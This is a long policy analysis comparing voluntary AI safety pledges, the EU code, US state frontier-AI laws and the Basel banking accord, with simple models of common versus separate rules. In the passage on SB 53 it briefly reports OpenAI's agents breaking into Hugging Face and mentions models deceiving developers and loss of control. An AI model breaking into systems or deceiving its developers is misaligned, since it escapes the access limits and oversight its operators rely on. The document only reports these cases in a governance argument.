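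The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. A senator who seeks unanimous consent for a bill this large can hardly expect to get it, and mostly wants to put opponents on record. Warner said afterwards that he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

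Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that a federal law should also deal with differing state laws. He said he was still working with the Senate majority leader and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risk. An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

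The timing makes it doubtful that the accord caused the lack of a law. That morning, before the executives sat down to lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were in trouble. But the accord gave politicians something to cite in place of a law. When reporters asked Johnson about regulation, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and made no commitment to legislate.

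### The four instruments on the scorecard

| Test | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: who joined | 20 companies in the end, some of them Chinese | 20 organisations in the first round of reports | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Six American companies |
| Agreement: how fast | In force at once; frameworks due in nine months | Reporting began 16 months after the code | Ten months to write, and two months late | About a week from idea to signature |
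| Agreement: how durable | Companies can rewrite their own frameworks | Each company decides whether to report | Lasts until standards replace it; companies may withdraw | Two months old |
| Soundness: depth | New frameworks at up to nine companies | Little beyond describing current practice | Outside evaluation and incident reports, with few exceptions | Outside auditors, if companies hire them |
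| Soundness: fit to the risk | Severe risks, with thresholds chosen by each company | Very broad | Four named risks, and a duty to look for others | Cyberattacks, weapons and models that break into systems |
| Soundness: means of checking | Anyone can read the frameworks, but nobody inspects | None | The Commission can demand evidence and fine | Auditors whom the companies choose |
| Soundness: ease of correction | Easy to strengthen, and just as easy to weaken | Needs agreement in the G7 | Review at least every two years | Easy for six companies and a task force |

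The EU code does best on soundness, mainly because law backs it. The accord does better than it did in September, and it reached Meta, which the EU code did not. Drafting speed hasn't been a reliable sign of quality or weakness. The accord took a week to write and leaves out almost everything difficult, but the Hiroshima code took longer and contains less that anyone can check.

### Scoring companies against their own promises

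The most direct study of whether companies keep AI pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers earlier promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned eight commitments into detailed criteria and searched for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

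A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But it could still publish an outside auditor's confirmation without revealing details that would help attackers, so secrecy doesn't fully excuse a zero. The researchers also have no scores from before the pledges, so the results don't show how much the pledges changed. Suppose OpenAI, which scored 83 percent, would have scored 75 percent without making any promises. The pledge would then have achieved (83 − 75) ÷ (100 − 75), or about a third of the possible improvement.

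Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a great deal without inventing anything. Most of them gave no number for the risk they would accept and did not say at what point they would stop development.

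These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a thin framework could score below a careless one that hired someone to write an excellent framework. The criteria may also be too demanding in places, because AI developers have nothing comparable to the millions of flights from which an airline can estimate its chance of a crash. But if a company hasn't written down when it would stop, nobody can later show that it should have stopped.

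Disclosure in general has got worse. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from the measurement, because the researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between editions. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that two years of transparency pledges had made the industry more open.

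There is less evidence from 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that had published or updated frameworks during 2025, but it found limited evidence of how well these work in practice. It is also hard to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, the kind of comparison needed for ISO/IEC 42001, because nearly every important Western developer has signed at least one code or pledge.

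### New habits, old habits and broken promises

The clearest change in company conduct is the set of frameworks that followed Seoul. The EU code has probably led to further changes, because signatories must now give the Commission documents and incident reports that they didn't have to give anyone before, though these are mostly confidential. The accord could bring outside auditors into companies that have never had them, but whether it has won't be known until after the December deadline.

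Much of the rest was already happening. In April 2025, researchers compared the safety measures in the third draft of the EU code with companies' own publications. For most of the measures, they found similar statements from at least five companies. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the accord's signatories were already taking some of its steps or had promised to.

Those clauses can still be useful. A common rule based on the practice of the best five companies can require real changes from the sixth. It can also stop the five from lowering their standards, which is a serious possibility when they are racing one another. But if the five have signed and the sixth hasn't, as happened with Meta in Europe, the only benefit left is keeping the five from lowering their standards.

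Companies have not kept some of their promises. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, set itself a May 2025 deadline for the final version, and missed it by three months. Several other companies that signed the pledge at Seoul had published no framework by the pledge's deadline. They faced some criticism but no penalty.

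Other cases are harder to classify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had kept them, and the text was loose enough to support either claim.

Companies can also change a promise before they break it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that commitment, arguing that stopping would achieve little while competitors carried on. Anthropic was open about the change, but the same argument makes any unilateral limit unstable. The Seoul promise not to deploy models above a threshold therefore depends on each company's willingness to leave its threshold unchanged.

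OpenAI offers the best example of a case where a pledge may have changed what a company did. The day before the White House lunch, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The Seoul commitments are supposed to produce such decisions, and this one presumably cost the company money. But it also followed a summer of hacking incidents and intense public pressure, so there is no way to tell how much the pledge influenced it.

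### A first draft of the law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of codes have three good arguments. Codes are fast, which matters because AI changes quickly. People who know how to test frontier models can help write them. And codes give legislators something tested to copy if they later want a binding rule. The last argument has the best evidence. Company frameworks hardly existed before 2023. The Seoul commitments spread them, the EU code then required them from its signatories, and in 2025 California passed a law that obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Those rules would have been much harder to write if no company had tried the idea first.

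Critics argue that codes reassure people without protecting them and give governments an excuse to wait. The public seems harder to reassure than they fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about nine days before the accord, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). Politicians may be easier to reassure, or have more reason to act reassured. The Straits Times also reports that in 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift is a reason to have someone other than the signatories and the White House check how the promises turn out, though it doesn't show that he bought a soft accord.

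The more serious charge against codes and pledges is that they delay legislation, and the evidence for this is mixed. Europe passed its law first and used a code to fill in the details, so the code could not have delayed the law. In the United States, the 2023 pledges came with no federal law, and three years later another White House accepted similar promises from many of the same companies. Congress might well have failed to act even without the pledges, since its members disagree about state laws and about how much power to give a regulator. Still, each new pledge has given opponents of a law an alternative to point to.

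The evidence so far supports using codes to prepare for a law or fill in its details, but gives little support to using them in place of one. Pledges have been fairly good at getting companies to write things down. When a promise became burdensome, companies have mostly been free to miss it, reinterpret it or change it. Of the four, only the EU code could lead to a fine for doing so, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will impose one.

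## When is a poor common rule worse than many different rules?

An AI company can now face fines in Europe for conduct that only a voluntary accord covers in the United States. A common rule would be simpler to follow, but one that every government can accept is often worse than the rules some of them would have written alone. Whether it is still worth having depends on what is wrong with it, whether countries may go beyond it, and how the harm spreads.

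### What can be wrong with a common rule

A common rule can be too weak to change much. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, support the principle that AI should be fair. But Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) write in *Global AI governance* that the EU applies this principle by banning facial recognition (though its final law bans only some uses), while China allows systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

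A common rule can also target the wrong thing. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. Chatbots that people could use for many purposes became popular in late 2022, and they did not fit that scheme. Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that this largely blindsided people who had worked on the subject for years. The EU could still fix the text because it was not yet law.

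Finally, a common rule can block a better one. Sometimes it legally forbids anything stricter. It can also make reform politically difficult, because ministers think they have dealt with the problem and companies that have paid to comply don't want to pay again. This damage is easy to miss at first because it grows as people discover better rules that they can't adopt.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor sets a minimum that parties may exceed, while a ceiling forbids stricter rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the US Clean Air Act as an example of a floor, because California can require cleaner air than the federal standard, but no state can allow dirtier air. The EU's AI Act is both a floor and a ceiling for most of what it covers, because member states cannot relax its requirements and, with some exceptions,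 cannot add to them.

In the earlier example, five states could agree unanimously on a testing rule of at most 20. Suppose that without a treaty each would pass the law it wants at home.

| Arrangement | Strictness in the five states | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Common floor of 20 | 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 52 | 20 |
| Floor and ceiling of 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |

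The weak floor does a little good. If the same number is also a ceiling, average strictness falls by more than half. The least strict state is equally strict in both cases, so the ceiling does no extra harm if safety depends only on that state. When the rule is too strict, the floor is more harmful because it forces every state to be too strict, while a ceiling at that level hardly matters.

The usual argument for a ceiling is that a company can design one product and know it is legal everywhere. Buzbee (2007) replies in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that a ceiling leaves every decision to one institution at one time. If that institution has poor information, or an industry has captured it, nobody else can try something better. A floor leaves other regulators free to set stricter rules, and what they learn can help correct the common rule.

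In practice, a minimum standard can become something like a maximum. Trade law has this effect when governments must be ready to defend rules stricter than an international standard. A minimum standard also does little good if governments treat it as a reason to stop working on their own laws.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

A minimum safety standard can even make products less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The two companies share the revenue, and both work on safety because customers pay more for a safer product.

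Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, so that each receives 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product. Each also pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer brings the model to a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1. Each earns 1 − 0.5², or 0.75.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, which is less than it already achieves. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

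Setting floors for both companies avoids this. If the developer has to reach 0.6 and the finished product has to reach 1.2, the product becomes safer and both companies earn 0.84. Each benefits from the other's extra work, which neither would have done alone.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so the companies they can most easily regulate are local ones that adapt foreign models. A weak minimum standard for these companies can backfire by displacing safety work that developers were doing to please their customers. This effect is smaller when the likely victims are outsiders, as in an AI-assisted attack, because customers pay less for safety in those cases and developers do less voluntary work to begin with.

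### Five countries and one rule

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a poor common rule is still worth having. Five jurisdictions each write a rule, and each rule has a 0.7 chance of being adequate, independently of the others. Alternatively, all five adopt one rule by consensus, which has only a 0.4 chance of being adequate because they have to water it down.

The better choice depends on how the separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). In a weakest-link problem, one party's failure is enough to harm everyone, as when each landowner on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The patchwork is then safe only if all five rules are adequate:

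0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

In a best-shot problem, one success is enough for everyone. This could happen with AI if other countries copy the good rule, or if companies build all their products to meet it. The patchwork then fails only if all five rules are inadequate, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998

In the remaining case, the total harm is the sum of the harm in each country. The patchwork protects 70 percent of countries on average. The common rule protects either all of them or none, for an average of 40 percent.

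In the last column of the table, countries can go beyond the common rule. When the common rule is inadequate, each country's own rule is still assumed to have a 0.7 chance of being adequate.

| How harm spreads | Five separate rules | One rule, nothing stricter allowed | One rule as a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure harms everyone | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Harm adds up by country | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
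| One good rule is enough | 0.998 | 0.40 | 0.999 |

The floor does best in every row, so a poor common rule is much easier to defend if it is only a floor. But companies may insist on a ceiling in return for accepting any rule. In this model, that bargain is worth making only when one failure harms everyone, where it raises the chance of safety from 0.17 to 0.40. In the other two cases, countries would do better to refuse and keep their separate rules.

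The common rule's advantage in the weakest-link case also depends on compliance. The figure of 0.40 assumes that all five countries follow the rule. If each has only an 80 percent chance of doing so, the figure falls to 0.4 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.13, which is worse than five separate rules that their governments fully enforce. So if nobody can check compliance, a common rule may be worse than separate rules even where common rules should do best.

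A common rule that drew on the best experts could instead be better than the average national rule, even after some dilution. The UN's AI panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so some national rules might have a much lower chance of being adequate than 0.7.

### Which AI risks fit which case?

A model that can help someone create a pandemic is the clearest candidate for a weakest-link problem. If a developer in one country publishes the model's weights, people everywhere can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. For this reason, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes open release as an urgent gap in governance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even well-governed states remain exposed, because AI systems share infrastructure, data and supply chains across borders.

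Such a model can only be released from a country where someone can build it, and people disagree about how many of those countries there are. If there are two, having different rules is safe with probability 0.7², or 0.49, which is better than the common rule. If there are three, the probability drops to 0.34, which is worse. The case for a common rule on frontier models therefore gets stronger as more countries become able to build them.

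It is also debatable whether one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory skill, and other countries can screen orders for synthetic DNA or prepare vaccines. The better these defences are, the less the world depends on every developer being careful.

Many everyday harms stay mostly within one country. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts applicants in the country that allows it, and a faulty medical device hurts patients where hospitals use it. For harms like these, replacing better national rules with a poor common rule would leave people in those countries less protected and do little for people elsewhere.

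Research comes closest to a best-shot problem. AI Impacts (2016) compares the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe to defending the Earth against asteroids, since one country's solution could protect everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) also classes methods for proving that software behaves correctly as best-shot problems, but it treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, similar to disease surveillance. Loss of control is a best-shot problem while researchers look for a solution, because someone only has to invent a method for controlling AI once. It then becomes a weakest-link problem, because every developer of a dangerous model has to use that method.

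A strict law can also spread if companies find it cheaper to build one product for every market. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the law comes from the EU. But a company can make a separate version for the market with the strict law or stay out of it. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A good rule in one market is more likely to be enough when it changes how a company trains a model than when it requires a warning label that the company can remove in other markets.

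### When countries make the same mistakes

Real governments copy each other's laws and rely on the same experts, so their mistakes are not independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all five countries follow the same source. That source has a 70 percent chance of being right, and all five rules are adequate if it is right and fail if it is wrong. The other 50 percent of the time, the countries decide independently, as before.

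Copying raises the patchwork's chance of safety from 0.17 to 0.43 in the weakest-link case, slightly better than the common rule, but lowers it from 0.998 to 0.85 in the best-shot case. It makes it more likely both that all five countries get the rule right and that none of them does. When harm adds up by country, the average is still 70 percent, but the chance that every country fails at once rises from 0.2 percent to about 15 percent, compared with 60 percent under the single common rule. The main fear about one global regulator is that every country would share a mistake that only one would otherwise have made.

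Countries can also get a common rule without negotiating one. If four of five countries copy a good law from the fifth, they avoid the compromises that a consensus text requires. They still have to choose the right law to copy, and a government that copies a law it doesn't understand may enforce it badly.

Countries also react to what others do. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions come closer to the ideal amount in weakest-link problems, because nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for their failure. They fall further short in best-shot problems, where everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

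This makes the patchwork's prospects less extreme than in the model, but it probably doesn't reverse the ranking. In the weakest-link case, each country would need about an 83 percent chance of writing an adequate rule for the patchwork to match the common rule. In the best-shot case, the patchwork stays ahead unless each country's chance falls below about 10 percent. Good incentives also can't help a government that wants to be safe but doesn't know which test to require.

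### Learning and lock-in

So far, the model covers only how good each rule is on the day governments adopt it. But a patchwork of different rules lets countries compare results and copy what works, while a common rule may be hard to change once adopted, which is called lock-in. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that AI institutions are especially likely to cause lock-in. Nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years, and the institutions that governments set up now will help or limit their successors.

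Suppose that each country with an inadequate rule has a 25 percent chance of fixing it each year. An inadequate common rule has only a 5 percent chance of being fixed, because the consensus that diluted it also makes it hard to amend. The discharge limits for oil tankers lasted 24 years, so 5 percent may not be too pessimistic. The table shows the chance of safety in the weakest-link case, where the common rule started ahead.

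| Years after adoption | Five separate rules | One common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Separate rules start to work better than the common rule in the third year, which is a strong argument for them if the earlier failures are small enough to learn from. If one failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the first two years matter most, and the common rule is still the better choice. To learn about rare disasters before they happen, countries would also need reports of near misses, which companies and governments often keep to themselves.

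Lock-in affects national laws too. Schiff notes that the EU will find it harder to make major changes to the AI Act now that it is law. The five countries would also learn more slowly if companies in each country had spent heavily on complying with that country's own rule.

### "A fate worse than fragmentation"

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues considered whether a central international body should govern AI. They concluded that a well-designed body could be better than a patchwork of institutions, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

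They argue that a central body would have more political power and could stop institutions from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members took nearly three decades to agree to phase them down. A central body would also be easier to take part in. Small countries and charities can't send people to every meeting, and several bodies would compete for the same scarce AI experts.

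A central body is slow to create and may be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to capture, although a patchwork of institutions favours the richest companies because they can attend every forum. A central body that fails publicly could also discredit better proposals for years. One that survives without achieving much might be worse, since it could become a "blockade against better efforts". A patchwork would fail as completely only if all its institutions failed at once.

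Cihon and colleagues are undecided about forum shopping, in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade forum to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. But campaigners also used forum shopping to get a treaty banning landmines after talks elsewhere stalled. It helps whoever can move an issue, and the United States has led most of the successful moves.

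Their argument is about institutions, which differs slightly from a choice between rules. One body could administer different rules for different countries, and several bodies could promote the same rule. But lock-in matters in both cases, and it is the strongest part of their argument because it explains how a poor body can be worse than none.

Suggested remedies for a poor common rule include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date. A sunset clause is risky if renewal requires consensus, as the lapse of the WTO's ban on duties on electronic transmissions showed. It would be safer to keep an AI rule in force until members replace it, and to let a two-thirds majority amend it.

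### Should AI have many centres of authority?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries and water systems that users, companies and several levels of government managed together, without one authority in charge of everything, an arrangement called polycentric governance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies her work to AI and argues that a network of institutions may suit it better than a single point of control. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) expects that different places can discover workable rules faster and that many centres are harder to capture than one.

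Roberts and colleagues also prefer to strengthen the existing institutions. Progress can then continue in one forum when another is stuck, as they think happened with climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. They consider the present patchwork inadequate and want its institutions to share information and agree on common goals. They admit that participants can shirk their responsibilities. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation in 2021 had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed policies into practice.

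In Ostrom's cases, fishers who overfish their own bay lose much of their catch, so they have a good reason to correct a bad rule. A country that lets a developer release a dangerous AI model has less reason to correct its rule, because it may get most of the profit while others share the harm. Local experiments are a good way to find out which hiring rules work, but they are a poor way to find out which bioweapon safeguards fail, because a failure could harm people far outside the place that ran the experiment.

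In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the hope that a polycentric system will lead to experimentation and learning "very glass-half full", because states and companies with power over AI may have little reason to use that power for a common end. He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. The many countries outside these initiatives therefore have little influence on what their members learn.

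Supporters also expect a polycentric system to be more resilient because one regulator can catch what another misses, but this works only if their duties overlap. If five regulators each check every model and any one of them can stop its release everywhere, this is a best-shot problem, and a dangerous model gets through only if all five miss it. If each regulator checks only the models built in its own country, this is a weakest-link problem, because a dangerous model gets through when a single regulator misses it. However, overlap also blocks more safe models. If each regulator wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe models and their errors are independent, the five together would block about 41 percent.

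*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise in which countries coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and the ability of their systems to work together, but otherwise keep different rules. The model supports coordination on existential risks that one careless developer could cause. The case for a common rule on rights is mostly moral, since a violation in one country may do little harm in another.

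A poor common rule may also fail to last. Guey and colleagues use the idea of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge existing ones. A common rule that suits only those who wrote it could therefore lead to two rival systems, each with its own rule and with members less willing to learn from the other side.

### Can developers choose the laxest home?

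The main objection to a patchwork is that developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Shipowners have long done something similar by registering their ships in countries with lenient rules. If AI developers did the same and could still sell everywhere, even everyday harms would become a weakest-link problem, because good laws in other countries would do little to constrain them.

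Governments can prevent much of the movement of AI developers to countries with weaker rules by regulating what companies sell within their borders, wherever they build it. The EU's AI Act works this way, so a developer that leaves Paris for a country without an AI law still has to obey the Act to sell its model in Paris. Frontier developers also need huge data centres, advanced chips and skilled staff, which limits where they can go. Moving is easier for a small company that adapts someone else's model.

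Rules on sales don't cover a company that uses a dangerous model internally, or people who download published weights from abroad. In these cases, one country's failure is most likely to harm the others, so a common minimum standard would be most useful.

Mutual recognition, in which each country accepts products that another has approved, could reopen the gap that is closed by rules on sales. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends it, along with regular reviews of safety standards, to deal with differences between national rules. Mutual recognition would save companies from repeating similar tests in every market. But if five countries recognised one another's approvals without first agreeing on a minimum standard, a developer could get its model approved by the least demanding of them and sell it in all five.

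## What does the record show where rules were unified and where they stayed divided?

The five-country model shows how a poor common rule could do worse than a patchwork, but its numbers are invented. Two real cases offer some evidence. Bank regulators around the world have shared a rule on capital since 1988, including through a global crisis. American states have started to write their own laws on frontier AI, while Congress and the White House argue over whether to override them.

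### One capital rule for the world's banks

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, which central bank governors from a group of rich countries founded in 1974, writes the international rules on how much capital banks need. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking* classes these rules as soft law, so they bind banks only once governments put them into national law. More than a hundred countries eventually did this with the first accord, of 1988. It required banks to hold capital of at least

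8% × risk weight × value of the asset

for each asset they owned. The weights were meant to reflect how risky each kind of asset was.

| Asset worth $100 million | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Top-rated mortgage securities (added later) | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Rich countries' government bonds | 0% | Nothing |

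A bank could sell $100 million of its mortgages, buy top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages, and cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million. If the securities then lost 2 percent of their value, the loss would exceed that capital.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that common rules like these can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. If every country uses the same weights, banks everywhere have a reason to buy the same assets, and one wrong weight can hurt them all at once. She said in a lecture that this may have helped fuel the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015).

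### How much of the crisis can Basel explain?

The accord didn't prevent the crisis. In *Faulty Basel*, Levinson (2010) wrote that decades of international agreements had done little to protect the world from a financial meltdown. It is harder to show that the common rule made the crisis worse.

The best evidence for Romano comes from countries that were stricter. Before 2008, many large banks kept mortgage securities in separate companies called conduits, which needed very little capital although the banks had promised to cover their losses. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and their banks largely stayed out of the business. So capital rules did influence what banks bought. (Spanish banks got into serious trouble a few years later anyway, through loans to property developers at home.)

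But the economists Erel, Nadauld and Stulz found that top-rated securities made up a trivial share of the assets of the typical American bank before the crisis. The large holdings were at a few big banks that also created such securities. If the weights alone had driven the buying, small banks should have bought them too. A national regulator can also make the mistake first. American regulators introduced the 20 percent weight for private mortgage securities in 2002, two years before the Committee finished a revised accord that included it.

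Banks may also grow alike without pressure from regulators. *Appreciating diversity* summarises three reasons that Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner gave for this: governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, no bank takes into account the danger that its similarity creates for the others, and bankers tend to copy one another. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, still wanted regulators to act, and criticised the Committee's post-crisis rules for ignoring the lack of diversity.

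Defenders of a common minimum reply, with good reason, that countries would otherwise undercut one another. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, but the banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because they held less. An international rule weakened that objection. A working group of the Basel Committee later reported that the average capital ratio of large banks in its member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, though some of the increase might have happened anyway.

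Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek measured undercutting more directly. From 1998 to 2007, British regulators set a different capital requirement for each bank they supervised, but branches of foreign banks in Britain answered to regulators in their home countries. The study found that when the requirement rose, the supervised banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more. That extra lending offset about a third of the effect, which is a serious loss, but most of the stricter national rule's effect remained.

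The evidence supports a common minimum for bank capital more strongly than it supports a common list of safe assets. The accord combined the two. It legally set only minimum requirements, so any country could have demanded more capital for mortgage securities, but the shared risk weights still encouraged banks to hold the same kinds of assets.

### Romano's alternative

Romano doesn't want to abolish the accord. She proposes a way for countries to depart from it:

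1. A country tells the Committee which rule it wants to replace and what it would use instead.
2. Regulators from other countries review whether the change would endanger the global financial system.
3. If they approve it, they monitor the results and reassess the departure periodically.
4. If the departure turns out to increase global risk, they disallow it.

For example, a country might replace risk weights with a simple cap on a bank's total assets. If its banks did better in the next downturn, other countries would learn from it, and if they did worse, most of the world's banks would not have made the same mistake.

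Her case rests on uncertainty. Regulators don't agree on how to measure the risk of a general collapse, they can't predict how banks will react to a rule, and they don't know what the next financial product will be. The same uncertainty makes the review difficult, because a departure can look harmless for years and do harm only in a crisis. The reviewers would also come from countries whose banks compete with the applicant's.

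Countries that are free to set their own rules may not do so. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) reports that many poorer countries are adopting Basel standards that fit their banks badly and that a small group of mostly rich countries wrote. They adopt them partly because they worry about their reputation and about competition.

### What California and New York require

The United States has no comparable common rule for AI. California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill in 2024, then in September 2025 signed a much narrower one, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

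These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they test for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

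New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it mostly follows California's law, but developers must register with a new state office and help fund that office. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, which is the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

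| | California | New York | Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published and followed | Published and followed | The same, and it must meet federal minimums |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | To a new Commerce Department official |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | No | No | Yes, for 90 days at a time |
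| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order to halt |

Both state laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their safeguards work. That is a little harsh, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore the framework it publishes, which the Seoul commitments did not.

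SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer can be reportable without an injury, but only if it also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so the law may not have required a report of the most worrying AI incident of the year. The summary of the federal bill lists loss of control without mentioning injury.

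### The attempts to override the states

The first federal proposals would have removed state rules without putting anything in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In November, StateScoop reported that House Republican leaders wanted to add similar language to a defence bill, but they dropped the plan.

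President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the Commission can override state law. By the end of November no court had decided the matter.

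The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the state's 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The governor had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the replacement.

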